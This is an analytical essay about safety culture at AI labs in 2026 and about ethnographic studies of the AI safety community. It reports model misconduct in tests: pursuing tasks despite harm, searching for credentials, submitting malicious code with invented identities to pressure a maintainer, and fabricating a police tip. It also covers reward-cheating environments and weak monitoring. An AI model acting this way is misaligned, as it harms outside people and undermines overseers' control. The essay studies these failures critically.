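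Whether people called this an escape or a leak, the open connection is poor evidence of normalization. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about it, so they couldn't have come to accept it. The same is true of a gap in Anthropic's safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons, which went unnoticed for eleven months, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). AI as Normal Technology reports that many security practitioners attribute the summer's incidents to companies' failure to take basic precautions, which is a simpler explanation for the open connection than normalization.

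The explanation would change if someone had seen an earlier warning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that a check of recent internal tests found other misconfigured environments, which models had used without getting into any outside system. The parallel with the O-rings would be close if staff had already known about some of these and dismissed them because nothing had happened, but there would be no parallel if nobody knew of them until the check. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone knew earlier, and an ethnographer would want to ask.

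The models' behaviour fits Vaughan's account better. In September Anthropic identified two faults behind the incidents. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and they had been willing to do harm to finish a task. The company had already described milder forms of both in its system cards, the reports on testing that it publishes when it releases a model. Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, had searched for users' credentials. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal that the problem was this serious. The company judged the incidents more severe than anything in its system cards but not a new kind of failure.

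That may well be correct, but a booster engineer could have said the same about an O-ring that had eroded more deeply than the last. Putting an anomaly in a familiar category makes it easier to study, but also easier to accept.

By the spring of 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments, the tasks on which a model practises, faster than it could vet them, and some rewarded cheating. Automated monitors flagged flawed environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in use. The reviewers may have had good reasons, since monitors do raise false alarms. In the invented field note, T. wrote off four failures as "grader noise" in much the same way.

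### Stopping, disclosing and changing one's mind

Several of Anthropic's actions are hard to reconcile with steady drift. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of cheating. In April, months before anyone knew of the incidents, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than a tenth of the environments in use. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. These steps took time in a competitive year. In July it halted its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts.

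A pause isn't decisive, however. NASA also delayed flights and made repairs, then flew again. The outcome depends on whether people resume under a stricter standard or under the old one with a new precedent. Anthropic says that outside testers must now verify that an environment is sealed before every test, and that the model's instructions must state what it may attack. These rules are stricter, but a fieldworker would have to see whether people still follow them after many tests.

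Public disclosure is stronger evidence against concealment than against normalization. People inside NASA knew about the O-ring damage, and the engineers recorded it carefully. A system card could come to work like one of NASA's risk charts, where recording a problem is part of the procedure for going ahead. But anyone can read a system card and object, whereas NASA's charts circulated among people who shared its assumptions.

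Anthropic's change of mind is better evidence against drift. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists, among other criticisms of the company, a letter to Congress that also blamed the misconfiguration and that Anthropic later walked back. By 9 September Anthropic had rerun parts of the tests with altered evidence. Mythos 5 mostly carried on when given clearer evidence that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about what the models believed. Anthropic revised its reassuring interpretation after six weeks, whereas at NASA such an interpretation became the basis for the next decision.

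Another case made the first reading harder to defend. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in a test, so no hidden misconfiguration could explain what the model did. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 launched the attack 83 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

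Incidents continued to emerge in October. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) describes one in which Claude Haiku 4.5 found a web page about an unsolved murder during a test, made up a tip and sent it to the police, whose system classed it as spam. The harm was slight, and an organisation used to such incidents might have ignored it. Anthropic made the incident public and restricted internet access in all its internal tests until it could confirm that its controls worked.

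Less is known about how OpenAI arrived at its incident. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. According to METR's account, which beSpacific (2026) reposted, they concentrated on one week in July and did not cover earlier incidents during training. Those earlier incidents would matter most to a study of normalization. They correspond to the first shuttle flights that came back with damaged O-rings, and staff decisions about them might explain why the safeguards in July were so weak.

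David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes a statement in which Robinson says that companies aren't being nearly careful enough and that the discussion has to include culture as well as rules. He was well placed to judge, though people who resign in protest aren't a fair sample of the staff.

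### Inviting the reviewers in

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of the risks from its own models, and METR reviewed parts of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions) was low. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

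Reassurance of this kind stops being valid as models improve. The O-rings had survived earlier flights partly because none had taken place in such cold weather, so their record in mild conditions was little guide to how they would perform on a 36°F morning. METR's reason for calling the risk low is sound for the models it considered, but applying the rating to their successors would be a mistake.

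Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues partly from the past, claiming that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. Barkett and colleagues would recognise this as false assurance, but it is one of four arguments for the same conclusion, and the others rest on how Anthropic trained the models and on tests of them. The value of the argument from experience depends on whether severe misalignment in an earlier model would have been detected. NASA's engineers could take a returned booster apart and measure the erosion, but well-hidden misalignment might leave nothing to measure.

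Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". An organisation that was simply getting used to danger would be more likely to leave the rating unchanged.

Invited review has a mixed record as independent oversight. For the October review, the reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions. In May, METR had published a review that found an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and Anthropic was expected to revise that report. METR would probably not have published such a finding if it had grown too close to Anthropic.

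METR had much more access, including internal data and interviews with staff, for a study it published in November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason, that the material could speed up other developers, is plausible, but readers have to take METR's word for conclusions they can't check. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

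METR accepts no payment for this work, though Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that companies give it access to models and free use of them. METR also depends on companies inviting it back. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that it has trouble hiring enough researchers. Still, "weakened" seems the wrong word for oversight of AI companies in 2026, because outside review of them is new and has been growing, whereas Boeing's regulator had once been stronger. Oversight of AI companies may be too weak, but its history differs from Boeing's and calls for different evidence.

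### What to look for inside a lab

Nearly all the evidence from 2026 comes from what companies chose to publish or let a reviewer see. A fieldworker in a lab could test each mechanism more directly, if she decided beforehand what would count for and against it:

| Mechanism | Would support it | Would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Testers with an unexplained result ask for a delay, and managers tell them to prove that the model is dangerous or let it go | A release slips because nobody could show that the model was safe, even though a rival is about to launch |
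| False assurance from past success | Staff accept a failed test because the last model failed it too and caused no harm, and they give no other reason | Staff reopen a risk they had accepted because the new model can do more, and ask for fresh evidence |
| Structural secrecy | A tester's doubt is in her notes but missing from the summary that reaches the person who approves the release, though nobody meant to hide it | The person who approves the release can explain the testers' main doubts and has read some of the failed runs |
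| Weakened independent oversight | An outside reviewer softens a finding for fear of losing access, or lets company staff do the checking | A reviewer publishes a finding that the company disputes, the company changes its plans, and it invites the reviewer back |

An ethnographer who watched a single decision could draw conclusions only about that decision. One delayed release or hurried meeting doesn't show that later releases will be delayed or that the organisation is gradually accepting more danger. She would need to follow the same kind of problem over many months, as Vaughan did with the O-rings.

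The fieldworker would also need to know what people believed. Suppose a tester signs off a failed result. If the tester says over lunch that she thinks the model is dangerous and signed because she was afraid for her job, she gave in to pressure. If she never opened the file, she was careless. It is normalization only if she looked at the failure, recognised it as a departure from the standard, and sincerely thought it was fine because earlier failures had been fine.

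Anthropic's dismissed flags would be a good place to start, because each one presumably left a dated record. A researcher could read the reasons for one year's dismissals in order and ask the reviewers about them before they forget. If the reasons shrank from a paragraph of analysis to "same as last time" while the flaws stayed as serious, that would support Vaughan's account. Anthropic says it is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. If reviewers went back to environments they had already passed and withdrew some of them, that would count against Vaughan's account.

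## What studies of the AI safety community have found

Many people who test AI models learned what to worry about before they joined a company. They read the same few books, argued on the same forums or took a course run by the AI safety community. Studying that community can therefore help explain why a lab treats one result as alarming and another as noise. Few researchers have studied it up close. The best-known study relies on public documents, the fieldwork studies are small, and some of the most revealing material comes from a journalist.

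### How a worry becomes a field

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* in the journal First Monday. They chose the subject in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, later convicted of fraud, was funding AI safety work through his FTX Future Fund. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed recalled that she had kept meeting people from the tight-knit AI safety community as a graduate student at Berkeley and wanted to see what so much money would do. She asked her colleagues why the study would matter if the community dissolved within a year. The fund collapsed in November 2022, but the community kept growing.

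Much of the community's thinking comes from two movements. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to try to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them also accept longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, a forum that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded for people who want to reason better. Ahmed and colleagues argue that these two movements and the people who study existential risk have merged into a single "epistemic community", with its own values and ways of producing knowledge.

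Ahmed and colleagues relied mainly on material the community has published, such as forum posts, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize announcements. To identify who was doing AI safety work, they looked at who received money from the Future Fund. Their study is closer to document analysis than to ethnography. It uses Knorr Cetina's idea of an epistemic culture but has no fieldwork comparable to the year she spent in a laboratory. Ahmed has also interviewed people about their daily work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend. CITP, the Princeton centre where the group worked, lists those interviews as a separate project.

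The First Monday article covers four kinds of activity, each of which either recruits people or helps turn a shared worry into something members treat as known.

A student who is uneasy about AI can consult 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that came out of effective altruism. It rates problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are, and for years AI safety scored well on all three. It also runs a job board. In *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed mentions OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the British government as places to apply. The student may therefore end up working for a company whose products caused the unease. Ahmed adds that AI safety can hardly be called neglected any more.

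The forums also speed up research. Members post work that hasn't been peer reviewed, and others build on it very quickly because they believe time is short. This is a good way to develop a promising idea, but readers can easily mistake five posts for five independent pieces of evidence when four of them rely on the first.

**Forecasting.** Forecasters turn hunches into numbers that other people can average, quote and plan around. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews from 2024 discussed below, cites three collections of predictions about when AI will match people at intellectual work. A survey with 1,714 respondents had a median of 2047. Two forecasting websites, with 154 and 313 participants, had medians of 2031 and 2032. The medians differ by up to 16 years, so quoting only one means choosing which group to believe. The habit of forecasting has spread well beyond the community. Hendrix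 says that at a Senate forum on AI, Chuck Schumer went round the room asking people for their probability of doom.

Researchers can't directly test whether AI might turn against us, so their papers address smaller problems with measurable answers. Ahmed's example is watermarking, which marks a chatbot's output so that others can tell a machine wrote it. She considers it useful but doubts that it does much about the worst scenarios, and she thinks researchers present such ordinary work as a way to save the future. In any field that studies a large problem through small ones, it is hard to know whether solving the small ones helps with the large one. Killing cancer cells in a dish doesn't show that a treatment cures patients, but cancer researchers can run clinical trials to find out, whereas nobody can run an equivalent trial for human extinction.

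The organiser of a prize competition chooses the question, funds the prizes and picks the judges, so people who have never read LessWrong may spend months on a problem that its members consider important. In 2022 the Future Fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its own estimates of the risk from AI. Few funders pay people to prove them wrong, but entrants had to argue about the fund's probabilities. A critic who thought it pointless to assign a probability to such a risk would have found it hard to win.

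Together, the four activities convincingly explain how the field grew, but the claim that it forms one community is less well supported. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors used Future Fund money to get out of teaching for a semester and regarded it as just another grant. Counting everyone who took the money would therefore make the community look larger and more united than it was. But Ahmed and some colleagues had also seen forum posts that advised people not to mention a project's links to effective altruism, so a search for declared members would miss some. Researchers can't determine from documents alone how many people belong, because belonging depends partly on what people think they are doing.

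In 2019 Ahmed met people who wore effective-altruism merchandise and told her that they liked the community but didn't really identify with the movement. She heard such remarks in passing, some of them in China while she was doing fieldwork on another subject. A year-long study of these people might show whether they came to like the ideas or were mostly there for the company.

Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf edited the special issue in which the article appeared, which also contains Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres's attack on the ideologies behind AI companies. They told Hendrix that they had gathered papers about power that were hard to publish elsewhere, and that the contributors reviewed one another's work. Metcalf called the process supportive. It may have allowed good papers to be published that timid reviewers would have rejected, but it is also how a like-minded group ends up checking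 its own work, which is one of Ahmed's complaints about AI safety.

### Among the effective altruists

For a dissertation in the late 2010s, Dan Artus met members of the London branch of effective altruism to study how they use data when they decide what they ought to do. Milan_Griffes (2019), in *Radical Consequence and Heretical Knots*, introduced the dissertation to the movement's online forum, where readers picked out passages they liked or couldn't follow.

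Artus found that effective altruists cared a great deal about people, though critics often accuse them of caring about numbers instead, but that they did so in an unusual way. In his account, they first work out where they can do the most good, and then let themselves feel for the people or animals concerned. A member he calls Claire tried to keep emotion out of her ethical decisions, but told him it was fairly common to use emotion deliberately, for example by watching videos of factory farms when motivation ran low. Another member treated giving to an ineffective local charity as a guilty pleasure, like buying an ice cream.

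A survey would probably have recorded Claire as someone who prefers reason to emotion. It would have missed the videos.

Artus also noticed how much the members relied on a few organisations that evaluate charities. Claire readily said that she did, because the evaluators had done more research than she ever could. This reliance is sensible, since nobody can personally check whether deworming tablets work, but it means that a few organisations can redirect the whole movement if they change their minds. Some of effective altruism's largest funders later moved a good deal of money towards AI.

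The dissertation describes "Sarah", who volunteered with the London group but left because she didn't want to become the kind of person it encouraged her to be. She disliked what she saw as elitism, and would have preferred to think of their collective giving as a kind of tax rather than a personal triumph. One forum reader wasn't sure how much of the London community Artus had captured, but recognised that some people leave because they can't see themselves as a rich hero, even though they find no fault in the logic. If that is common, the people who stay will agree with each other more than the arguments alone would lead them to, because those who felt uncomfortable have left.

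One volunteer's example can't show that it is common. Artus also studied only one city, before AI dominated the movement's attention, and he was more interested in charity than in AI. His findings apply to the AI safety community only to the extent that it shares members and habits with the movement he studied.

According to UCLA, the doctoral student Sarah Paust is working on a newer project about how rationality and compassion shape each other in effective altruism, in the United States, the Netherlands and elsewhere. She wants to know how people are "(re)made" into effective altruists, and draws on anthropologists' work on religious conversion. The project has no findings yet. Its plan already describes the movement's vision as techno-utopian, a conclusion the fieldwork should be able to overturn. The term "conversion" could also mislead if it makes a slow drift through reading groups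 and job applications look like a sudden change. It would help to interview people who left, like Artus's Sarah, as well as those who stayed.

### Hope, despair and the basilisk

Beth Singler, who later analysed the "blessed by the algorithm" tweets, has proposed an "anthropology of anxiety", in which researchers pay explicit attention to moments of fear, describe the forms the fear takes, and trace the stories and beliefs that shaped it. She tried this approach on one hopeful group and one despairing group.

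The hopeful group met for two days in an oak-panelled room at an old British university, in the same week in 2016 that the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. About 60 people came, most of them young white men studying philosophy or science. One speaker, whom Singler calls E, told them they had a duty to phase out suffering by redesigning human beings, and that they should "not just be writing articles in journals". Singler joined the newcomers' discussion group. When she suggested that its search for the ultimate ground of goodness sounded like talk about God, the members strongly denied it.

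She keeps the comparison anyway. The hope of a perfected body and an end to death does resemble older religious hopes, and both come with a call to act. But the denial may show either that people had borrowed a religious pattern without noticing, as she suspects, or that the likeness struck her more than it affected them. To tell which, she would need to find something they did because of the pattern and wouldn't have done otherwise.

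She studied despair through LessWrong, where she mostly read without posting. Her main example is a 2010 thought experiment known as Roko's Basilisk, after the user who posted it and a mythical monster that kills with a look. In it, a future superintelligence is going to end all suffering, so every year of delay means more deaths. It might therefore punish everyone who knew it was possible and didn't help build it, even the dead, by recreating their minds in a simulation. So anyone who has read the argument has a reason to help, and would have been better off not reading it.

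Yudkowsky banned the topic. He wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers, even though he hoped its claims were false. Some members compared the argument to Pascal's wager, and others to what they had heard in Sunday school. Singler explains the fear as a reaction to feeling the presence of a mind where people didn't expect one, much as the anthropologist Mary Douglas explained disgust at dirt as a reaction to "matter out of place".

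Singler's account explains well why a strange idea can upset people who pride themselves on their reasoning, but it is a weak portrait of the AI safety community. The episode was years old when she wrote about it, and the argument became famous partly because outsiders found it funny. She also says that forum members responded to the threat by working to create the being that threatened them. Her evidence is largely accusations that the story was a way to raise money, and Yudkowsky's institute was trying to make sure that nothing like the basilisk ever existed. Her two days at the conference were fieldwork, but the LessWrong half of her study relies on public texts, and texts that people wrote to impress or frighten each other are a poor guide to how frightened they were.

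*Aligning the Self* (2026), a paper for the November meeting of the American Academy of Religion, describes a different kind of fear. It is based on fieldwork among Iranian immigrants who work as AI scientists in Silicon Valley. It examines how working on AI affects the scientists' own values, rather than the usual alignment question of how to make models conform to human values. The scientists carry feelings left over from an authoritarian religious upbringing into a place that expects everyone to keep improving. In two encounters, they use the vocabulary of AI to work on themselves. Someone might, for example, describe an old sense of guilt as bad training data.

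None of the other studies looks at what people brought with them from another country, although a large share of AI researchers in California come from abroad. But the scientists in this paper may not belong to the AI safety community. The paper's broadest claim is that talk of alignment is a technology of government, continuous with the way states once used statistics to manage populations. Two encounters can suggest that idea, but supporting it would take historical evidence about who adopted the vocabulary of alignment and what they used it for.

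### What a reporter and an interviewer heard

Few people in the academic studies work at frontier labs. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who covers San Francisco's AI circles, has talked to many who do. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, she described hour-long, off-the-record conversations with lab researchers, some of them friends and some strangers. She asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades. Almost all, whatever their politics, told her they had no idea.

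Sun then asked why they were building something they expected to destroy millions of jobs, and which some of them thought had perhaps a one in ten chance of killing everyone. Many believed the world would be far better if the technology went well. Many also thought it was coming regardless, so they might as well build it carefully themselves and own some shares when it arrived. People joke about escaping the "permanent underclass", meaning everyone who will have no economic power once machines do the work. Sun concedes that few take the phrase literally, but she has met young workers who chose a lab over other jobs for this reason, and a friend at Berkeley told her that half of the friend's doctoral cohort was finishing early to join a lab.

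Ahmed and colleagues explain how people enter the field through ideas, advice and grants. Sun adds that money and fear of being left behind also draw people in. She also heard things that people wouldn't post under their own names. One man at a conference workshop worried less about humans losing control than about "the monkeys" still being in charge. She thinks such views are rare inside the labs, though some who hold them are influential. She also found that "doomer" has become an insult in the start-up world, which may put young people off safety work. A researcher who read only the safety forums would not learn that the people who write there have low status among start-up workers.

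Nobody can check these conversations, and Sun doesn't say how many there were. Her interviewer wondered whether some of the talk was posturing. Sun answered that jokes let people say what they otherwise couldn't, and that this joke had affected where people work. The second claim is the better defence, because someone could test it by asking each year's graduates what other offers they turned down. 80,000 Hours, which published the interview, is the careers organisation that Ahmed studied.

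*Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the safety research non-profit FAR.AI, is a more systematic set of conversations. An interviewer asked 17 safety experts the same broad questions between March 2023 and February 2024, because many of their opinions existed only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations. Seven accepted some version of the standard story, in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes over the world, and two explicitly rejected it. Others worried more about instability, extreme inequality or people gradually losing influence. The interviewer found more opposition to the standard views than expected.

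Asked about the community's mistakes, members of the AI safety community said it had relied too much on theoretical argument, kept to itself, put people off with extreme views, and helped the leading AI companies, which intensified the race between them. Some thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake, and others regretted ignoring government for so long.

These findings complicate the picture of a single community but don't refute it, since people can share a way of producing knowledge and still disagree about what they have found, as physicists do. They do mean that a critic can't treat one well-known forum post as the view of the field. The sample is limited, however, because everyone in it already took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from Yudkowsky's institute was available, although several interviewees criticised it. The answers are also dated, since they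 concern models of GPT-4's generation. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews held in August and September 2025 with researchers currently or formerly at frontier companies. The interviewers promised anonymity and asked about deployment decisions as well as risks. Anonymity can make people franker, but it also means that readers learn little more about most of the interviewees than "research scientist".

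The main claims about the community rest on quite different evidence:

| Claim | What it rests on | What would test it better |
|---|---|---|
| Advice, forums and prizes draw people into AI safety | Public documents | Following newcomers to see what changed their plans |
| Some join for the company more than the ideas | Casual remarks to Ahmed | A year at one group's meetings |
| Some leave because they dislike who they would become | Artus's fieldwork, mainly one volunteer | Interviews with many former members |
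| Hopes for AI follow a religious pattern | Singler's two days of fieldwork, plus public texts | Finding a decision that the pattern explains |
| Lab staff expect great harm to workers and build anyway | Sun's off-the-record conversations | Watching what they do when they could slow down |
| Safety experts disagree about how AI could cause a catastrophe | 17 recorded interviews | A larger sample that includes Yudkowsky's institute |

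### The members who asked for an ethnographer

Before the London dissertation reached the effective altruists' forum, one member of the movement had posted a request for an ethnography of it. She argued that the movement's biggest disagreements were now about values, or about how realistic a catastrophe felt, rather than about facts. She also thought that as the movement turned to the far future, it was making fewer predictions that anybody could check soon, so members had little to expose their own wishful thinking. She wanted an outsider to report what the beliefs did for the people who held them, without getting drawn into debating them. Above all, she wanted to know which beliefs members had the strongest reasons to keep, whether or not they were true. She suggested that the movement might hire someone to do this regularly.

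Other members weren't sure that they needed an anthropologist. One just wanted people to write more openly about how they chose where to give money. Another doubted that this would work, because people write up the decisions that make them look good and keep quiet about the rest. An anonymous study might get franker answers. The woman who had started the discussion replied that she was instead looking for things that members were too deeply involved to see.

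The request is unusually clear, but no study has yet met it. When Artus's dissertation appeared on the forum, the first reader to comment had tried a chapter, got little out of it and asked whether someone could summarise the rest. Artus had explained how members live with a demand that has no natural limit, since they could always give more, but he hadn't sorted their beliefs by why they last. Ahmed and colleagues came closer with their account of how ideas spread through jobs and prizes, but they wrote more for the community's critics than for its members. An ethnographer who took up the request would also have to explain that a belief can serve a social purpose and still be true, as doctors' belief that antibiotics work is true and also gives them status.

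### Is the community too closed?

The 17 experts named insularity as one of the mistakes, and it has since been debated publicly. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Celia Ford reports that safety researchers have built a separate field alongside the universities, with its own training programmes, funders and places to publish. Coefficient Giving, a funder with roots in effective altruism, has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, as Ford discloses. Researchers must earn the trust of existing members to join the AI Alignment Forum, and doing alignment research professionally isn't enough.

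The computer scientist David Krueger has asked researchers outside universities why they don't publish in the usual machine-learning venues. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, gave a stronger reason when he pointed out that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. A model can be out of date by the time a reviewer reads the paper about it.

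Ford worries that people who fund, review, befriend and date one another may mistake agreement for truth. She cites researchers who compared studies of "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its users, with research on ape language in the 1970s, when scientists who hoped to find language read too much into the apes' behaviour. Her interviews and documents show that the connections exist, but only close observation could show whether they have led anyone to judge a friend's paper less critically.

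In the comments beneath the article, one Transformer reader wrote that most people who go through MATS, the best-known training programme, publish at a main conference, and that MATS sponsors NeurIPS, one of the largest. The reader added that the British government's AI Security Institute had tried hard to involve academics, and that the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid and dangerous progress, had worked closely with the sceptics who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. Another reader thought Ford's criticism was a few years out of date, since organisations now recruit well outside effective altruism, and asked whether universities would do better in a fair comparison. But someone who runs a safety programme agreed with Ford and complained of a start-up mindset that leaves too little time for checking assumptions.

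These are assertions in a comments section, though several of them would be easy to verify. If the one about MATS is right, it answers the charge that safety researchers avoid outside reviewers, but it doesn't show that anyone repeats their experiments. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its main result, though nine discussed their limitations properly. Navaie coded all ten himself and had no comparison group from the rest of machine learning, where researchers don't often repeat each other's work either. The pilot therefore shows a weakness in the papers, but not that insularity caused it.

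In 2026 the argument moved from research to politics. After a violent attack that safety groups condemned, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggested that the attack might have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a broad coalition to turn people's fear and anger into political action. A single attack is weak evidence for this claim. But the article also reports that some ordinary opponents of AI celebrated the attack, while people inside the safety community denounced it. Those opponents fear AI too, but most of them have probably never read a post on LessWrong, and no ethnographer seems to have spent time with them yet.

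## Where ethnography and existential-risk research conflict

Studies of the AI safety community explain how its members came to worry about human extinction, and some readers take the explanation as a reason not to share the worry. This exasperates members, because the studies describe their friendships and funding rather than address their argument about AI. Ethnographers and existential-risk researchers also disagree about whether anyone can learn about an unprecedented catastrophe by observing people at work, and about whether extinction deserves so much attention while AI is already harming people.

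### Funding, friends and the truth

A debunking argument moves from what causes a belief to a low opinion of it. Korman, in *Debunking arguments*, finds arguments of this type in disputes about religion, morality, mathematics and much else. Philosophers have used it against moral beliefs by pointing to their origins in evolution, as Kahane describes in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*. Against the AI safety community, it goes like this:

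1. People in the community believe that AI could cause extinction because funding, friendship and status spread the belief among them.
2. Funding, friendship and status don't track truth, meaning that they would have spread the belief just as well if it were false.
3. A belief that comes from a process that doesn't track truth is unsupported.
4. The belief that AI could cause extinction is therefore unsupported.

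A social explanation of belief in AI risk fits some people well. Suppose a student takes a safety course because it pays a stipend, makes friends there and gets a job that exists only because people fear AI. She has never checked the arguments, and she would lose her income and most of her social life if she gave up the belief. If she puts the chance of catastrophe at 30 per cent, her estimate deserves little weight.

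The jobs, forums and prizes that Ahmed and colleagues described can explain why so many people now work on existential risk, but not where the worry came from, because it predates the funding. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang 2024) quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines might come to dominate people. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had made their names in machine learning long before they warned about extinction.

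The claim that funding and friendship don't depend on being right is too general, because groups differ in what they reward. Status helps to correct errors if a safety organisation promotes a researcher who finds a hole in its main argument, but helps errors persist if people quietly stop inviting her to things. A fieldworker could look for members who lowered their estimates of the risk and find out how the group treated them afterwards. Ahmed, Artus and Singler didn't do this, so their studies don't settle whether the premise is true.

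Even if the first two premises were true, the belief might have other support. Suppose a horoscope warns a woman about travel, so she has her brakes checked. The mechanic's measurement might give her a reason to distrust the brakes, even though the horoscope didn't. Likewise, someone may start worrying about AI because a flatmate does, then spend two years testing models, and those tests might support the worry. Concluding that a belief is false because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. A careful debunker avoids it by concluding only that the belief lacks support, but then she has to rule out every other kind of support, which means reading the arguments and the test results.

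*Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) comes close to the fallacy of dismissing a fear because it comes from fiction. It lists the fear that an armed, autonomous AI could wipe out humanity among the overestimated dangers, and it holds that fiction fundamentally shapes what people expect of AI. But it also argues that faster computing doesn't seem to be enough to produce a runaway superintelligence, and the strength of that argument doesn't depend on where the fear came from.

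### The same treatment for sceptics

STS has a rule against this kind of debunking. In 1976 David Bloor, of the University of Edinburgh, set out what he called the strong programme in the sociology of knowledge. *Strong programme* lists its four requirements. Researchers should look for the conditions that bring a belief about (causality), study successful and unsuccessful claims alike (impartiality), use the same types of explanation for both (symmetry), and give explanations that also apply to sociology itself (reflexivity).

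Symmetry was the controversial principle of the strong programme in the sociology of science. Scholars had tended to explain errors by social pressure and truths by evidence, but symmetry requires the same kinds of explanation for both. If true and false beliefs both have social causes, finding a belief's social cause can't show whether the belief is true. Freedman (2005) stresses that the programme is exclusively descriptive and aims to explain why people hold their beliefs. A scholar who uses a social history of AI safety to dismiss the danger therefore breaks a rule of her own field.

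The rule also requires a social history of the sceptics. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the argument of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who holds that claims about AI destroying humanity are untestable and self-contradictory. His firm invests in AI companies, and he would probably lose money if governments slowed them down. Academic sceptics have different incentives. A doctoral student in a department that values exposing industry hype might hesitate to tell her supervisor that she fears superintelligence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that hardly any scholarly work develops the sceptical position systematically, because most arguments for it appear in the media. So sceptics, like the people on LessWrong, have learned a good deal from writing that was not peer-reviewed.

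None of this shows that Andreessen is wrong. His money leaves his argument exactly as strong as it was before.

Symmetry can leave the impression that all beliefs are equally good, since they all have causes. *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* suggests a way to avoid this. It argues that if science is more rational than other activities, something in its institutions must make it so, and sociologists should be able to find out what. For AI safety, that would mean studying what happens after someone finds a mistake, such as who hears about it and whether anyone changes an estimate.

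### TESCREAL

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, made the best-known attack on the community's origins. It is harsher than anything an ethnographer has written about the community. Gebru and Torres use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists look forward to posthuman minds spreading through space, and singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon.

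Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Gebru and Torres ask why so many organisations want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. They draw on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting about money, and histories of eugenics. Their argument has these steps:

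1. Early eugenicists tried to improve the "human stock" by controlling who had children, and twentieth-century eugenicists first developed transhumanism.
2. The other movements are closely connected with transhumanism and share many members with it.
3. They also share a vision in which AGI brings either paradise or doom, and a preoccupation with IQ that goes back to the eugenicists.
4. Billionaires who hold such views have put tens of billions of dollars into these movements, which has helped to drive the race to build AGI.
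5. The race harms marginalised people now, and companies that call themselves "AI safety" organisations use talk of existential risk to avoid answering for it.

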